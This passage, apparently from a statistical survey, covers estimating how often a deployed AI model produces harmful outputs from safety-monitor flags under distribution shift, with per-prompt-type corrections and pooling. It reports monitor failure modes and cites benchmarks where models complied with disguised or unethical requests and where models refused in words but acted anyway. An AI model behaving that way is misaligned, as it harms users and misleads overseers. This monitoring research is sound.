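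| Different collection | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |

Paraphrasing the prompts seems to have lowered F1 mostly by making the ranking worse, since choosing a new threshold with labels from the changed prompts recovered less than a fifth of the loss. Luo and colleagues conclude instead that thresholds fail before rankings, because F1 at the old threshold fell more than AUROC did, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. Paraphrasing in English hurt performance nearly as much as translation into Chinese, so a labelled set can be unrepresentative even if it covers the right subjects and languages.

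Recalibration didn't reliably transfer to other prompts either. A correction fitted on the original prompts cut calibration error on those prompts from 0.045 to 0.009, but raised it from 0.041 to 0.171 on the round-trip prompts, which the classifier ranked as well as the originals. Expectation-maximisation could therefore give worse estimates after a recalibration that looked successful on the labelled set.

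Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a monitor ranks prompts badly or has the wrong threshold. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on data from other sources. The probes may no longer have ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but if a test set contains only harmful prompts, a threshold that is too high is enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

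### The model that wrote the response

Monitors also make different errors on different models' responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, which found that guard models tend to be overconfident and that their calibration gets worse on responses from different models. The paper also presents 6,642 new human labels on four models' responses to harmful requests; many of the requests were disguised to get past the models' safeguards. On plain requests, in a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the HarmBench judge was right about 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Another judge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's responses, so no threshold would have worked well.

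People labelled only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the easy harmless ones, so these figures don't apply to ordinary traffic. But an estimate of rare harm depends mostly on the highest-scoring outputs, and harmful outputs in that group may be just as hard to tell apart from harmless ones.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic evaluator with human labels on 600 responses to requests for dangerous help. The evaluator missed 33% of harmful responses about biology and 11% of those about cyberattacks. It wrongly flagged 5 of 66 harmless responses about chemistry and none of 92 about cyberattacks. If 0.1% of chemistry responses were harmful, using the cyberattack error rates to estimate that share would give a figure about 8.5 percentage points too high. The true gap between the two false-positive rates could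 be much smaller, because their confidence intervals overlap and these two subjects had the highest and lowest rates of the five tested.

A preliminary breakdown by model is just as uncertain. The evaluator wrongly flagged 5 of 80 harmless responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and none of 100 from Claude Opus 4.7. It missed all five harmful responses from GPT-5.5, but five are too few to estimate a miss rate.

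Harm rates can also differ between models that receive the same prompts. Among the seven models that Mishra and colleagues tested, the share of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% to 6.2%. An operator that sends traffic to several models may need to include the responding model in the definition of each prompt type.

### Errors in the human labels

Some apparent monitor errors are labelling errors. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many of its classifier's false positives were prompts that the benchmark should arguably have labelled harmful. Timm and colleagues had people relabel all 84 cases where their evaluator disagreed with the first human labels, without showing them either verdict. The first label was wrong in 18 cases. But checking only disagreements can only lower the measured error rates, because it misses cases where the monitor and the labeller made the same mistake.

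Two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs for Mishra and colleagues. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, and they disagreed on 7.4% of the pairs. Differences of a few percentage points between false-positive rates could therefore partly reflect who labelled each set.

Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, show how strongly a few human labels can move an estimate. They gave 30 models unethical workplace requests and tools that could carry them out. A language-model judge then sorted the 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. One of the researchers labelled 83 of these cases, all in Portuguese, without knowing which model had produced them:

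| Judge's category | Share of all cases | Harmful according to the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complied | 86.19% | 21 of 24 |
| Refused in words but acted anyway | 8.57% | 17 of 21 |
| Used the tool to report or refuse | 4.07% | 0 of 25 |
| Ambiguous | 1.17% | 2 of 13 |

The judge counted the first two categories as harmful, which together make up 94.76% of cases. The estimate falls to 82.53% (95% interval 69% to 93%) when it uses the share of responses the human judged harmful in each category, weighted by that category's share of all cases. Three responses that the judge put in the "complied" category and the human considered harmless account for 10.8 points of the 12.2-point drop.

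Bonás and colleagues calculated the reweighted figure by assuming that the harmful share within each category is the same in all five test languages. They had human labels for only one of them, so they call the figure a sensitivity estimate.

### Rare harms in real traffic

These tests provide the least evidence about the case that matters most here, a deployed model that rarely produces harmful outputs. Most of them use benchmark prompts, and many have roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Mishra and colleagues' collection is closer to real conditions, but its harm rate is still more than 35 times the 0.1% assumed above, and most of its labels came from a language model.

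Many of the test sets are also too small to measure the false-positive rates that matter. LADE flagged none of the 750 harmless security questions with Llama-3-8B, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%, four times a prevalence of 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless examples of that type with no false alarms.

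The bias also depends on each prompt type's share of the traffic, which benchmarks can't supply.

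## Deciding what has stayed stable since the labels were collected

An operator who reuses old labels has to assume that some property of the old data still holds in current traffic. Operators usually assume that either the score distributions of harmful and harmless outputs or the calibration curve (the fraction of outputs at each score that are harmful) has stayed the same. The same scores can give a prevalence estimate twice as high under one assumption as under the other. Without new labels, the flag rate within each prompt type is often the most useful evidence about which assumption to trust.

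### Two assumptions, two estimates

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) names prior shift and covariate shift as the two most important ways in which new data can differ from labelled data. The adjusted count, histogram matching and expectation-maximisation all assume prior shift, in which the prevalence changes but the distribution of scores within each class stays the same.

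People who expect covariate shift usually assume a stable calibration curve instead. An output with a given score is then as likely to be harmful now as when the operator collected the labels. The operator reads each new output's probability of harm off the old curve and averages the probabilities. With only two possible scores, flagged and not flagged, this is the conditional calibration that Lee and colleagues found to be biased when the prevalence changes. In the running example, 23.7% of flagged outputs and 0.025% of unflagged ones were harmful in the old labels, so at a flag rate p the estimate is

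0.237 × p + 0.00025 × (1 − p).

The table applies both methods to several changes. The old labels come from a large random sample, and both methods ignore prompt types.

| Change since labelling | True prevalence | Flag rate | Adjusted count | Calibration curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.145% | 0.507% | 0.145% | 0.145% |
| Security questions double to 20% of traffic | 0.240% | 0.870% | 0.583% | 0.231% |
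| Harm rate triples within both types | 0.435% | 0.742% | 0.429% | 0.201% |
| Both of these changes | 0.720% | 1.250% | 1.043% | 0.321% |
| Harm stops completely | 0 | 0.390% | 0.003% | 0.117% |

When security questions double, the calibration curve does well partly because flagged outputs are harmful at similar rates in both types, 31% for chat and 21% for security. The shift in traffic therefore lowers overall precision only from 23.7% to 22.5%. The result also involves some luck, because two errors partly cancel. The curve overestimates harm among flagged outputs by 0.011 percentage points and underestimates it by 0.020 points among unflagged outputs, where harm is much more common in security questions than in chat.

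A different monitor could reverse the outcome. If the false-positive rate were 0.1% for both types of prompt, 89% of flagged security outputs would be harmful, compared with 31% of flagged chat outputs. After the same change in traffic, the adjusted count would give 0.236% and the curve only 0.186%.

When the harm rate triples, precision doubles to 49%, and the estimate from the curve misses most of the rise. The estimate would also fail to show a complete fix, because the curve would still count 24% of the false alarms as harmful.

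Both estimates change linearly with the flag rate. If the flag rate rises by one percentage point, the adjusted count rises by 1.2 points and the curve's estimate by 0.24. The choice of assumption therefore changes the size of any apparent trend fivefold, whatever caused the flag rate to move.

### Causes, labels and scores

Wu and Resnick link the two assumptions to two accounts of how labels arise. In medicine, the label often comes first, since a disease causes symptoms. If the disease spreads, more people are sick, but the distribution of symptoms among the sick stays the same. If a test depends only on the symptoms, its scores also keep the same distribution within each class.

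On social media, the text usually comes before the label, because readers judge from a comment's words whether it is toxic. If toxic comments become more common, readers still judge each comment as before, so the mix of texts changes while the chance that a given text is labeled "toxic" stays the same. This is called covariate shift.

Harmful outputs seem to fit the second story. A reviewer applies a written definition to the prompt and the response, so the same text should get the same label however often it occurs. This holds even when a new model writes harmful answers three times as often, provided that "input" means everything the reviewer reads, not just the prompt. With that definition, every row of the table above is consistent with covariate shift, yet the calibration curve is badly wrong in three of them.

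The reason, as Wu and Resnick show, is that many texts share a score. Suppose that two texts both score 0.8 and that one is harmful and the other harmless. If the harmful one becomes more common, the harmful share at 0.8 rises, although both texts keep their labels and their scores. A stable calibration curve therefore needs an extra assumption about the mix of texts at each score. (The problem would disappear if every text had its own score, but then the curve would be impossible to estimate from a sample.)

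Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, calls covariate shift "fragile". He proves that a score preserves covariate shift under every change in the mix of texts that the labelled population already covers only if the score is sufficient. A score is sufficient if, once we know it, nothing else in the text tells us more about whether the output is harmful. The flag in the running example is not sufficient, because knowing the prompt type changes the probability of harm from 31% to 21% among flagged outputs and from 0.005% to 0.21% among unflagged ones.

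Prior shift avoids this weakness because the distribution of texts within each class stays the same, and so does the within-class distribution of anything computed from those texts, including a score or a flag.

Even if the probability of being positive at each score stays the same, reducing the score to a flag can make the old precision wrong for new data. In one of Tasche's examples, 30% of the labelled items are positive, and the scores follow two bell curves 1.5 standard deviations apart. In the new data, items with a given score are as likely to be positive as before, but scores are much higher on average, so the true share of positives is about 76%. An estimate that used only flags and the old precision would be no more than about 65%, whatever the threshold.

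Knowing that reviewers judge texts consistently supports assuming covariate shift for whole texts. But the estimate uses only the monitor's scores, so that knowledge isn't enough for an operator. Wu and Resnick say the biggest limitation of their work is how little guidance they can give on choosing an assumption in practice.

### What happens when the assumption is wrong

To measure the effect of choosing the wrong stability assumption, Wu and Resnick simulated old and new datasets of 20,000 items each. They labelled up to 2,000 of the old items, spread across the range of scores, and fitted a calibration curve. They then estimated the prevalence in the new data twice, once with the old curve and once with a mixture model, which assumes that the distribution of scores within each class is stable.

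| What really stayed stable | Classifier | True prevalence, old → new | Mixture model | Calibration curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class score distributions | Strong | 20.0% → 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Class score distributions | Weak | 20.0% → 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23.1% → 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31.2% → 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

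Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate under the right assumption, but under the wrong one it either missed almost all of a threefold rise or overstated a two-point rise as 67 points. The strong classifier made both errors smaller.

That offers limited reassurance about rare harm, because the strong classifier in the third row gave most items a probability near 0 or 1, which left little room for the curve and the mixture model to disagree. The monitor in the running example has a high J, 0.83, but fewer than a quarter of its flags are correct. At a prevalence of 0.145%, a monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01% for 90% of its flags to be correct.

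#### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick also used both methods on real comments about news stories. For each of Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube, they had crowdworkers label about 1,150 comments from August 2021. They then scored comments from every week of 2022 with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, and estimated the share that readers would find toxic.

YouTube had the highest estimated share, at 12.9%, followed by Twitter/X at 9.4% and Reddit at 7.8%. But the choice of assumption affected the weekly figures much more than sampling error did. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X's estimated toxicity was lower than Reddit's if class distributions were assumed stable, but higher if the curve was.

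In May 2022, Perspective API changed and began scoring many comments much lower. Wu and Resnick fitted a separate calibration curve for the new version, using the same labelled comments. The mixture estimates still fell sharply after the change, while the curve estimates moved only slightly, up on two platforms and down on the third. Comments probably didn't become much less toxic that week, so Wu and Resnick take the steadier curve estimates as one reason to prefer the curve.

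It is a fairly weak reason, because little had in fact changed, and a method that shrinks every change will tend to show little change whether or not its assumption holds. A stronger test would include a real rise or fall in toxicity that human labels had confirmed.

### A comparison across several kinds of change

González and colleagues ran a broader comparison on their Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They trained each of six methods on 5,000 labelled reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews in test samples of 500 reviews. They varied the share of positives, the mix of products and the meaning of "positive", and repeated each setting with ten training sets and fifty test samples per training set.

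When only the product mix changed, averaging calibrated probabilities worked best. Even when all the labels came from one category and all the test reviews from the other, its average error was 5.5–6.5 percentage points, compared with up to 20 for expectation-maximisation. The table gives average errors, in percentage points, for cases where the share of positives also changed.

| Method | Share of positives differs by 50 points, same mix | Share rises from 50% to 75%, book share differs by 50 points | Share rises from 50% to 75%, labels all from the other category |
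| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw count | 16.6–16.7 | 7.3–9.3 | 6.6–23.1 |
| Average calibrated probability | 16.0–16.2 | 10.8–11.3 | 10.7–21.3 |
| Adjusted count | 8.6–8.9 | 2.2–3.8 | 5.3–22.5 |
| Probabilistic adjusted count | 3.6–4.2 | 2.2–3.2 | 5.6–19.0 |
| Histogram matching | 2.8–3.0 | 2.5–3.2 | 9.3–18.8 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 2.4–2.9 | 2.2–3.1 | 8.6–23.6 |

(Each range covers the two directions of the change in prevalence or mix.)

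Averaging calibrated probabilities was nearly as bad as the raw count once the share of positives changed by 50 percentage points. González and colleagues recommend it only when the share isn't expected to change much, which is awkward because the share is what the method is meant to measure. Expectation-maximisation was the best method under prior shift. It stayed accurate when half the product mix changed as well, but failed when the mix changed completely.

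The adjusted count's large errors in the first column came mostly from a few training sets in which only 2% of the reviews were positive or only 2% were negative. These sets had too few examples of one class to estimate the error rates reliably. In the running example, harmful outputs would make up far less than 2% of a random sample of traffic.

In the last experiment, González and colleagues changed the number of stars that made a review positive. All six methods got worse as the two definitions became more different, because nothing in unlabelled reviews shows that the definition has changed. An operator who rewrites the definition of harm has the same problem and can't correct the old labels statistically.

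Their main conclusion is that no existing method seems robust to all the types of shift they simulated. They also know of no general way to identify which type has occurred. The sizes of these errors don't apply to rare harm, because in most of the experiments positives made up at least a quarter of the test reviews. But the ranking of the methods reversed between types of shift, and the running example shows the same reversal at a prevalence below 1%.

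### Assumptions between the two extremes

Real traffic can change in both ways at once, as in the fourth row of the first table. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) examines two weaker assumptions that might cover such cases.

**Factorizable joint shift** allows the frequency of each combination of text and label to change by a factor of the form

u(text) × v(label).

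If u is always 1, only the prevalence has changed, which is prior shift. If v is always 1, only the mix of texts has changed, which is covariate shift. The assumption covers both and many combinations of them, but it is too weak to be useful here. Tasche notes that with two classes, a suitable pair of factors exists for any prevalence between 0 and 1, so we can't use the scores to rule out any value in that range.

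For example, if a monitor only flags outputs, the assumption is that the ratio of the odds of harm among flagged outputs to the odds among unflagged ones stays constant. Raising both odds by the same factor keeps that ratio but raises the prevalence of harm, even if the flag rate doesn't change.

The assumption is more useful when the operator already knows the new prevalence and wants to update the probability of harm for each output. Even then, the operator must make some assumption about the kind of change. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out that the old probabilities can be transformed in more than one way to make their average match a known prevalence.

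**Sparse joint shift** is more promising. It assumes that within each group of outputs, such as those from one prompt type, the score distributions for harmful and harmless outputs each stay the same. The size of each group and its harm rate may both change. Tasche gives the example of a medical test whose overall error rates change because the patients are different, while its error rates for people of a given age and sex stay the same.

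This assumption holds in every row of the first table, including the one with both changes. It also gives a unique solution as long as the classifier is reasonably accurate within each group. However, Tasche calls finding a suitable grouping an open problem when theory doesn't supply one, and he doubts the existing brute-force searches. Prompt types are a natural choice for an operator, but the earlier evidence about language, style and the responding model suggests that grouping by subject matter alone may not be enough.

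### Checks that need no new labels

#### Flag rates within each prompt type

When security questions double in the running example, the flag rate stays at 0.145% for ordinary chat and 3.77% for security questions. When harm triples, these rates rise to 0.235% and 5.31%. The overall flag rate rises in both cases, but an operator can tell them apart by splitting it by prompt type.

The same comparison works for whole score distributions. Tasche shows that if covariate shift holds and the distribution of inputs within each group hasn't changed, the harm rate within each group hasn't changed either. The operator can then keep the old harm rates and update only the traffic shares, which gives the true prevalence of 0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.240%.

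A stable flag rate does not prove that nothing has changed, because a rise in harmful outputs could be offset by a fall in false alarms. A rising flag rate within one type of prompt could mean that the model has become more harmful, or that users have started to ask about something harmless that the monitor wrongly flags.

#### The fit of the mixture

If prior shift holds, some mixture of the old class distributions should reproduce the new scores at every level. The earlier three-band example shows what a failure looks like. Half of the harmful outputs of each type reach the top band, and harmless security questions are thirty times as likely as harmless chat to land there.

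After security questions double, the top band alone gives an estimated prevalence of 0.27%, while the lower band of flags gives 1.06%, so no single prevalence fits both. At 0.27%, the old distributions would put about 456 of every 100,000 outputs in the lower band, but the monitor would put about 715 there, a difference far too large to be due to chance. When harm triples instead, the two bands give estimates of 0.43% and 0.42%, and the mixture fits well.

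This test can therefore rule out prior shift if the fit is bad, but it can't confirm it. With a single threshold, any flag rate between the old false-positive and true-positive rates fits some prevalence perfectly, so the test can't reject prior shift in that range. The test can never reject a stable calibration curve, because such a curve is compatible with any distribution of scores the labels cover. More generally, Tasche states that without labels from the new data, one can't distinguish prior shift from covariate shift using the data alone.

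#### Impossible estimates

A negative adjusted count clearly shows that the estimate is too low, but an estimate that is too high can look plausible, as the 0.583% does after security questions double. The calibration curve's estimate is an average of probabilities, so it always lies between 0 and 1 and can never reveal an error by being negative.

#### Disagreement between methods

Running both methods shows how much the answer depends on the assumption, but not which answer is right. With a single threshold, the gap between the adjusted count and the curve's estimate depends only on how far the flag rate has moved, so the gap adds no evidence about why the rate moved. In the first table, the adjusted count is the higher estimate in all three rows where the flag rate has risen, and the better estimate in two of them.

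Comparing the pooled estimate with the type-by-type estimate is more informative. Tasche proves that if prior shift holds overall, sparse joint shift holds for every grouping, so the two estimates should agree apart from sampling error. After security questions double, the pooled estimate is 0.583% and the type-by-type estimate is 0.240%, which rules out prior shift.

Wu and Resnick suggest another check, using two independent classifiers. The operator applies both methods to the scores from each classifier, and the method whose two estimates agree better has the more plausible assumption. This could easily mislead. Suppose that the operator adds a second monitor that catches 70% of harmful outputs and flags 0.5% of harmless ones, whatever the prompt type. After security questions double, the results are:

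| | First monitor | Second monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusted count | 0.583% | 0.240% |
| Calibration curve | 0.231% | 0.156% |

Choosing the method whose two estimates are closer together would mean choosing the curve, even though the second monitor's adjusted count is exactly right. The curve estimates are close mainly because both have moved so little from the old prevalence of 0.145%. Two monitors can also agree because they make the same mistakes. The large gap between the two adjusted counts is still useful because it shows that at least one monitor's error rates have changed.

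### Comparing error rates between models and periods

If the operator has labels from more than one model, period or prompt type, the most direct check is to compare the monitor's error rates between them. For evaluators who want to reuse a judge's error rates from one model on another, Fiedler proposes calculating J for each model and the difference between the two values. A low J makes any correction unstable, and a large difference suggests that the models can't share error rates.

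Fiedler tested the idea in simulations of two models whose true accuracies differed by five percentage points. In one series, the two models' values of J differed by only 0.05 while the judge got steadily worse. The 95% intervals from shared error rates contained the true difference in accuracy too rarely even at moderate values of J, and the bias grew as J fell. In the other series, J was 0.3 for the first model and increasingly higher for the second. Once the gap in J reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was further from the true difference in accuracy than the raw scores were, and its intervals contained that difference less often.

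The biology questions from MMLU-Pro would have triggered both warnings. On these questions, using the same judge error rates for both models put Gemma 3, the more accurate model, 33 points behind Qwen. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.13 to 0.46. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed a similar difference in J and also put Gemma 3 behind, by 22 points.

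Using separate error rates for each model did not fix the adjusted count. With Mistral Large, the adjusted count's interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. A version of prediction-powered inference that used labels from both models correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at about 15 points instead of 4.8.

The mathematics questions show why an evaluator shouldn't rely on the check. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and for both judges the interval for the difference in J included zero. Estimates that used shared error rates still put Gemma behind by 9 points with one judge and 6 with the other, and neither interval included zero. Fiedler therefore treats the two numbers as warning signs, not as a test that an evaluator can pass.

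J is a poor warning signal when harm is rare. After security questions double in the running example, the monitor's pooled J falls only from 0.827 to 0.810, while the estimate becomes more than twice the true prevalence. With 500 harmful examples from each period, the standard error of the difference in J would be about 0.024, so the operator would probably not notice the change. If the true-positive and false-positive rates rise by the same amount, J stays constant while the estimate becomes inaccurate.

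The false-positive rate is the better number to compare because it causes nearly all of the bias. In this case it rises from 0.39% to 0.68%. Although that is a large relative change, the operator would need about 10,000 randomly chosen harmless outputs from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Reviewing a hundred new flags would take far less work, because the two assumptions imply very different precision: 56% and 24% when security questions double, and 48% and 24% when harm triples.

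## Estimating each prompt type separately

An operator can remove the bias caused by a changing mix of prompts by correcting the flag rate within each prompt type and then averaging the results, weighted by each type's current share of traffic. This works only if the monitor's error rates within each type stay the same.

### The procedure

The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort all outputs into types, using a rule that works for every output, labelled or not.
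2. From the labelled outputs, estimate the monitor's true-positive rate rₖ and false-positive rate fₖ in each type k.
3. Measure each type's current flag rate pₖ and solve for its harm rate, πₖ = (pₖ − fₖ) / (rₖ − fₖ).
4. Average the harm rates, weighting each by the type's current share of traffic.

An operator who prefers to fit whole score distributions can do so within each type and then average in the same way.

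In the running example, step 3 gives (0.0014495 − 0.001) / 0.899 = 0.05% for ordinary chat and (0.0377 − 0.03) / 0.77 = 1% for security questions. The table shows the same calculation after three changes, always with the original error rates.

| Change since labelling | Chat: flag rate → harm rate | Security: flag rate → harm rate | Estimate | True prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.145% → 0.05% | 3.77% → 1% | 0.145% | 0.145% |
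| Security questions double | 0.145% → 0.05% | 3.77% → 1% | 0.240% | 0.240% |
| Harm rate triples within both types | 0.235% → 0.15% | 5.31% → 3% | 0.435% | 0.435% |
| False-positive rate on security questions rises to 4% | 0.145% → 0.05% | 4.76% → 2.29% | 0.274% | 0.145% |

The estimate is exactly right when either the traffic or the harm rates change, and also right, at 0.720%, when both change. The separate harm rates show whether a trend comes from the model or from what users ask.

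The labelled set doesn't need the same mix of types as the traffic. The earlier set, with half of its harmful outputs and half of its harmless outputs from each type, gave a pooled estimate of −1.25%. Estimating each type separately with the same set gives the right answer. Within each type, the labelled harmful and harmless outputs must still be typical of their class.

The sorting rule must cover all the traffic, because steps 3 and 4 need every type's flag rate and share. This rules out categories that only a human reviewer could assign. The rule can make mistakes, as long as the operator applies the same rule to the labelled set and the traffic. For example, if an automatic classifier files 5% of security questions under ordinary chat, the error rates measured for ordinary chat already include those questions. If security questions then double, the misfiled ones make up a larger share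 of chat, which raises the estimate by about 0.02 percentage points. The pooled estimate is off by 0.34 points after the same change.

### When the errors change within a type

The method fails in the last row of the table, where the monitor has started to flag 4% of harmless security questions instead of 3% and nobody has noticed. The estimate nearly doubles although the prevalence hasn't changed. The pooled correction would give 0.265%, so splitting the traffic doesn't protect against this error.

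The false alarm rate for a prompt type can rise even if the monitor hasn't changed. Suppose that half of the harmless security questions are about malware and half are about network settings, and that the monitor flags 5% of the former and 1% of the latter. It then flags 3% of harmless security questions overall. If malware questions grow to three-quarters of the total, that rate rises to 4%. An operator who had split the security type in two would still get the right answer. If the false alarms rose because of new slang, or because an updated model words its harmless answers differently, a finer split wouldn't help and the operator would need new labels.

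*Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) describes a formal version of the mixture-fit check, which an operator could run within each type. The test simulates many datasets from the best-fitting mixture to see how often chance alone produces a misfit as large as the observed one. In simulations, it raised false alarms at about the intended rate of 5% and usually detected when the negative class's scores had moved. Like the informal check, it can miss a change. For example, if harmless outputs began to score exactly like harmful ones, a 100% harmful mixture would fit perfectly.

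Reading some flagged outputs is a more direct check. About 38% of flagged security outputs would be harmful if the harm rate on security questions had risen to 2.29%, but only 17% would be if the false-positive rate had risen instead.

### How finely to split

Leaving two groups of prompts in one type causes a bias that follows the same rule as the pooled bias. When harm is rare, it is roughly the difference between the groups' false-positive rates times the change in traffic share, divided by J. For malware and network questions, the rates differ by 4 percentage points, and a quarter of the security questions, or 2.5% of all traffic, moved from one group to the other. The bias is therefore 0.04 × 0.025 / 0.77, or 0.13 points, nearly as large as the prevalence. If the rates differed by 0.1 points and 5% of traffic moved, the bias would be about 0.006 points, which is too small to justify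 a separate type.

Prompts can be split by subject, language, style and responding model, but the number of types grows quickly. Five subjects, four languages and three models make 60 types. Ten thousand labelled outputs would give an average of 167 per type, and a type with no false alarms among 167 harmless outputs could still have a false-positive rate of 1.8%.

Splitting the estimate by prompt type doesn't necessarily make the total noisier, because the errors in the separate types partly cancel when the operator averages them. With 1,000 labelled harmless outputs in the same proportions as the traffic, uncertainty about the false-positive rates gives the total a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points with or without the split. With 500 from each type instead, the standard error with the split falls to 0.17 points.

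Clipping negative estimates to zero prevents this cancellation. Suppose the operator has 500 labelled harmless chat outputs and knows the true-positive rate and flag rate exactly. There is a 61% chance that the monitor flagged none of the 500. If it flagged none, the estimated harm rate for chat is 0.16%, and if it flagged one or more, the estimate is negative. Over many such samples, the estimates average 0.05%, the true rate, but clipping the negative ones raises the average to about 0.10%. With dozens of small types, each type would add a similar upward bias. It is better to keep the negative estimates and clip only the final average, if at all.

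#### Which error rates need splitting

The operator can save a lot of effort by estimating only the false-positive rate separately for each prompt type. If harmful examples are scarce, the operator can use the pooled true-positive rate of 0.831 for both types. The estimate is still 0.145% before security questions double and 0.236% afterwards, when the true rate is 0.240%. If the operator instead uses separate true-positive rates and the pooled false-positive rate, the estimate after security questions double is 0.633%.

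This works because, as shown earlier, the estimate is far less sensitive to the true-positive rate when harm is rare.

### Partial pooling when labels are sparse

Some types will have too few labels for a usable false-positive rate of their own. Partial pooling is a compromise between a separate rate for each type and one rate for all. A common version assumes that the log-odds of the types' false-positive rates follow a bell curve:

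log(fₖ / (1 − fₖ)) ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

The data determine both μ, the typical value, and τ, the spread between types. Each type's estimate moves towards μ, and moves furthest for types with few labels. If τ is large, the types differ widely, so the estimates barely move.

Dias, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian approach to sharing information on sensitivity*, applied such models to a blood test that looks for DNA from more than 50 kinds of cancer. The test's true-positive rate differs greatly between cancers, and many cancers had only a few cases. For stage 1 tumours, the observed rate ranged from 0% for thyroid cancer to 100% for cancers of the liver and bile duct. Dias and colleagues compared several rules for deciding which cancers may borrow from which:

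- All cancers share information within each stage.
- Cancers known to release little DNA into the blood, such as bladder, kidney and thyroid cancer, stay out of the sharing.
- The model estimates, for each cancer, the probability that it belongs with the rest.
- Cancers share only within groups chosen in advance.

The data most strongly supported sharing only within stage 4, but Dias and colleagues preferred a model that shared within every stage and left out the cancers expected to have low rates. This model made the early-stage estimates more precise, though large differences between cancers limited the gain. They based the exclusions on published evidence about tumour DNA, and an operator could use similar outside knowledge to group prompt types. For example, questions about malware and weapons might reasonably share a false-positive rate, but probably not with questions about cooking.

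Sharing information between prompt types carelessly can add as much error as it removes. Suppose an operator expects about 0.4% of harmless outputs of any type to be flagged, and gives this expectation the weight of 250 labelled outputs. The next table shows the resulting estimates if the labelled security questions produce false alarms at exactly their true rate of 3% and the chat estimate is exactly right.

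| Labelled harmless security outputs | False alarms among them | False-positive rate after pooling | Prevalence estimate (truth 0.145%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 | 1.14% | 0.378% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.48% | 0.211% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 2.94% | 0.153% |

With 100 labels, the pull towards 0.4% adds 0.23 percentage points to the estimate. Without pooling, the same labels would give a standard error of about 0.22 points, so the operator has replaced noise with a bias of about the same size. This bias affects the type with an unusual false-positive rate, which is the type that needed its own rate.

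#### A prevalence that fell as the model grew

Analysts can also partially pool the harm rates. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *When Bayes goes bad*, describe how this went wrong in a survey of COVID-19 antibodies among blood donors in Melbourne in late 2020. Of 4,799 samples, 77 tested positive. In validation studies, the test had detected 97 of 102 known cases and raised 3 false alarms among 800 samples from before the pandemic. (That false-positive rate, 0.375%, happens to be almost the same as the pooled rate in the running example.)

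The analysts let prevalence vary with location, a socio-economic index, sex and age, but used one pair of error rates for everybody. They then weighted the groups by their shares of the city's population. As they added variables, the estimated prevalence kept falling towards zero.

A fall in the estimate could have been legitimate, since the donors weren't a random sample of the city. To check, Kuh and colleagues used the model to estimate the prevalence among the donors themselves, without reweighting. That estimate fell in the same way, so the model was causing the fall. In simulations where the false-positive rate was known, adding variables made no difference. When the model also had to estimate that rate, the downward trend appeared, and it was larger with fewer validation samples.

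They couldn't attribute the whole effect to a single cause, but they found a feedback loop. Each new variable came with its own weak prior, and together these priors amounted to a stronger prior on the overall prevalence. That changed the model's estimate of the false-positive rate, although the validation data were the same. The model then counted more of the positive tests as false positives, which lowered its estimate of the prevalence.

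The same could happen to an operator who estimates error rates and the harm rates of many prompt types in a single Bayesian model. Kuh and colleagues recommend building the model layer by layer and checking the results at each step. An operator could add one set of types at a time and watch for a steady drift in the total. If holding the false-positive rates fixed stops the drift, the feedback loop is the likely cause. A larger validation set also helps; in the simulations closest to the original analysis, the drift disappeared as the set grew.

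### Harm rates that vary with a covariate

Some characteristics of traffic, such as the date or the length of a conversation, don't divide naturally into types. Regression can estimate how prevalence varies with these characteristics, which statisticians call covariates.

Vaz and colleagues extend the linear-equation methods to estimate π(z), the prevalence when the covariate has the value z. Their regression ratio estimator uses the same formula but replaces the overall traffic average with the average at z, estimated by a smooth regression. The two class averages still come from the labelled set. Their example is a company tracking the share of favourable reviews of a product over time. They tested the method on simulated data in which prevalence rose and fell in waves between 0 and 100%. When the classifier was weak, the method followed the waves much better than a raw count, which flattened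 them. Both worked well with a strong classifier.

The class averages in the formula don't depend on the covariate z, so the method assumes that harmful outputs have one average score and harmless outputs another, whatever the value of z. The simulation satisfied this assumption. Vaz and colleagues say that how far it can be relaxed is still unresolved.

Prompt type badly violates the assumption. In the running example, with the pooled error rates and z as the prompt type, the formula gives −0.29% for ordinary chat and 4.09% for security questions, when the true rates are 0.05% and 1%. The two errors cancel when the estimates are averaged by traffic, which gives the pooled estimate of 0.145%. But the published version of the method trims negative values to zero, which raises the average to 0.409%.

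Deb, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Two-component Mixture Model in the Presence of Covariates*, make the same assumption in a model for whole distributions. In the notation used here, it is

m(s | z) = π(z) h₁(s) + (1 − π(z)) h₀(s).

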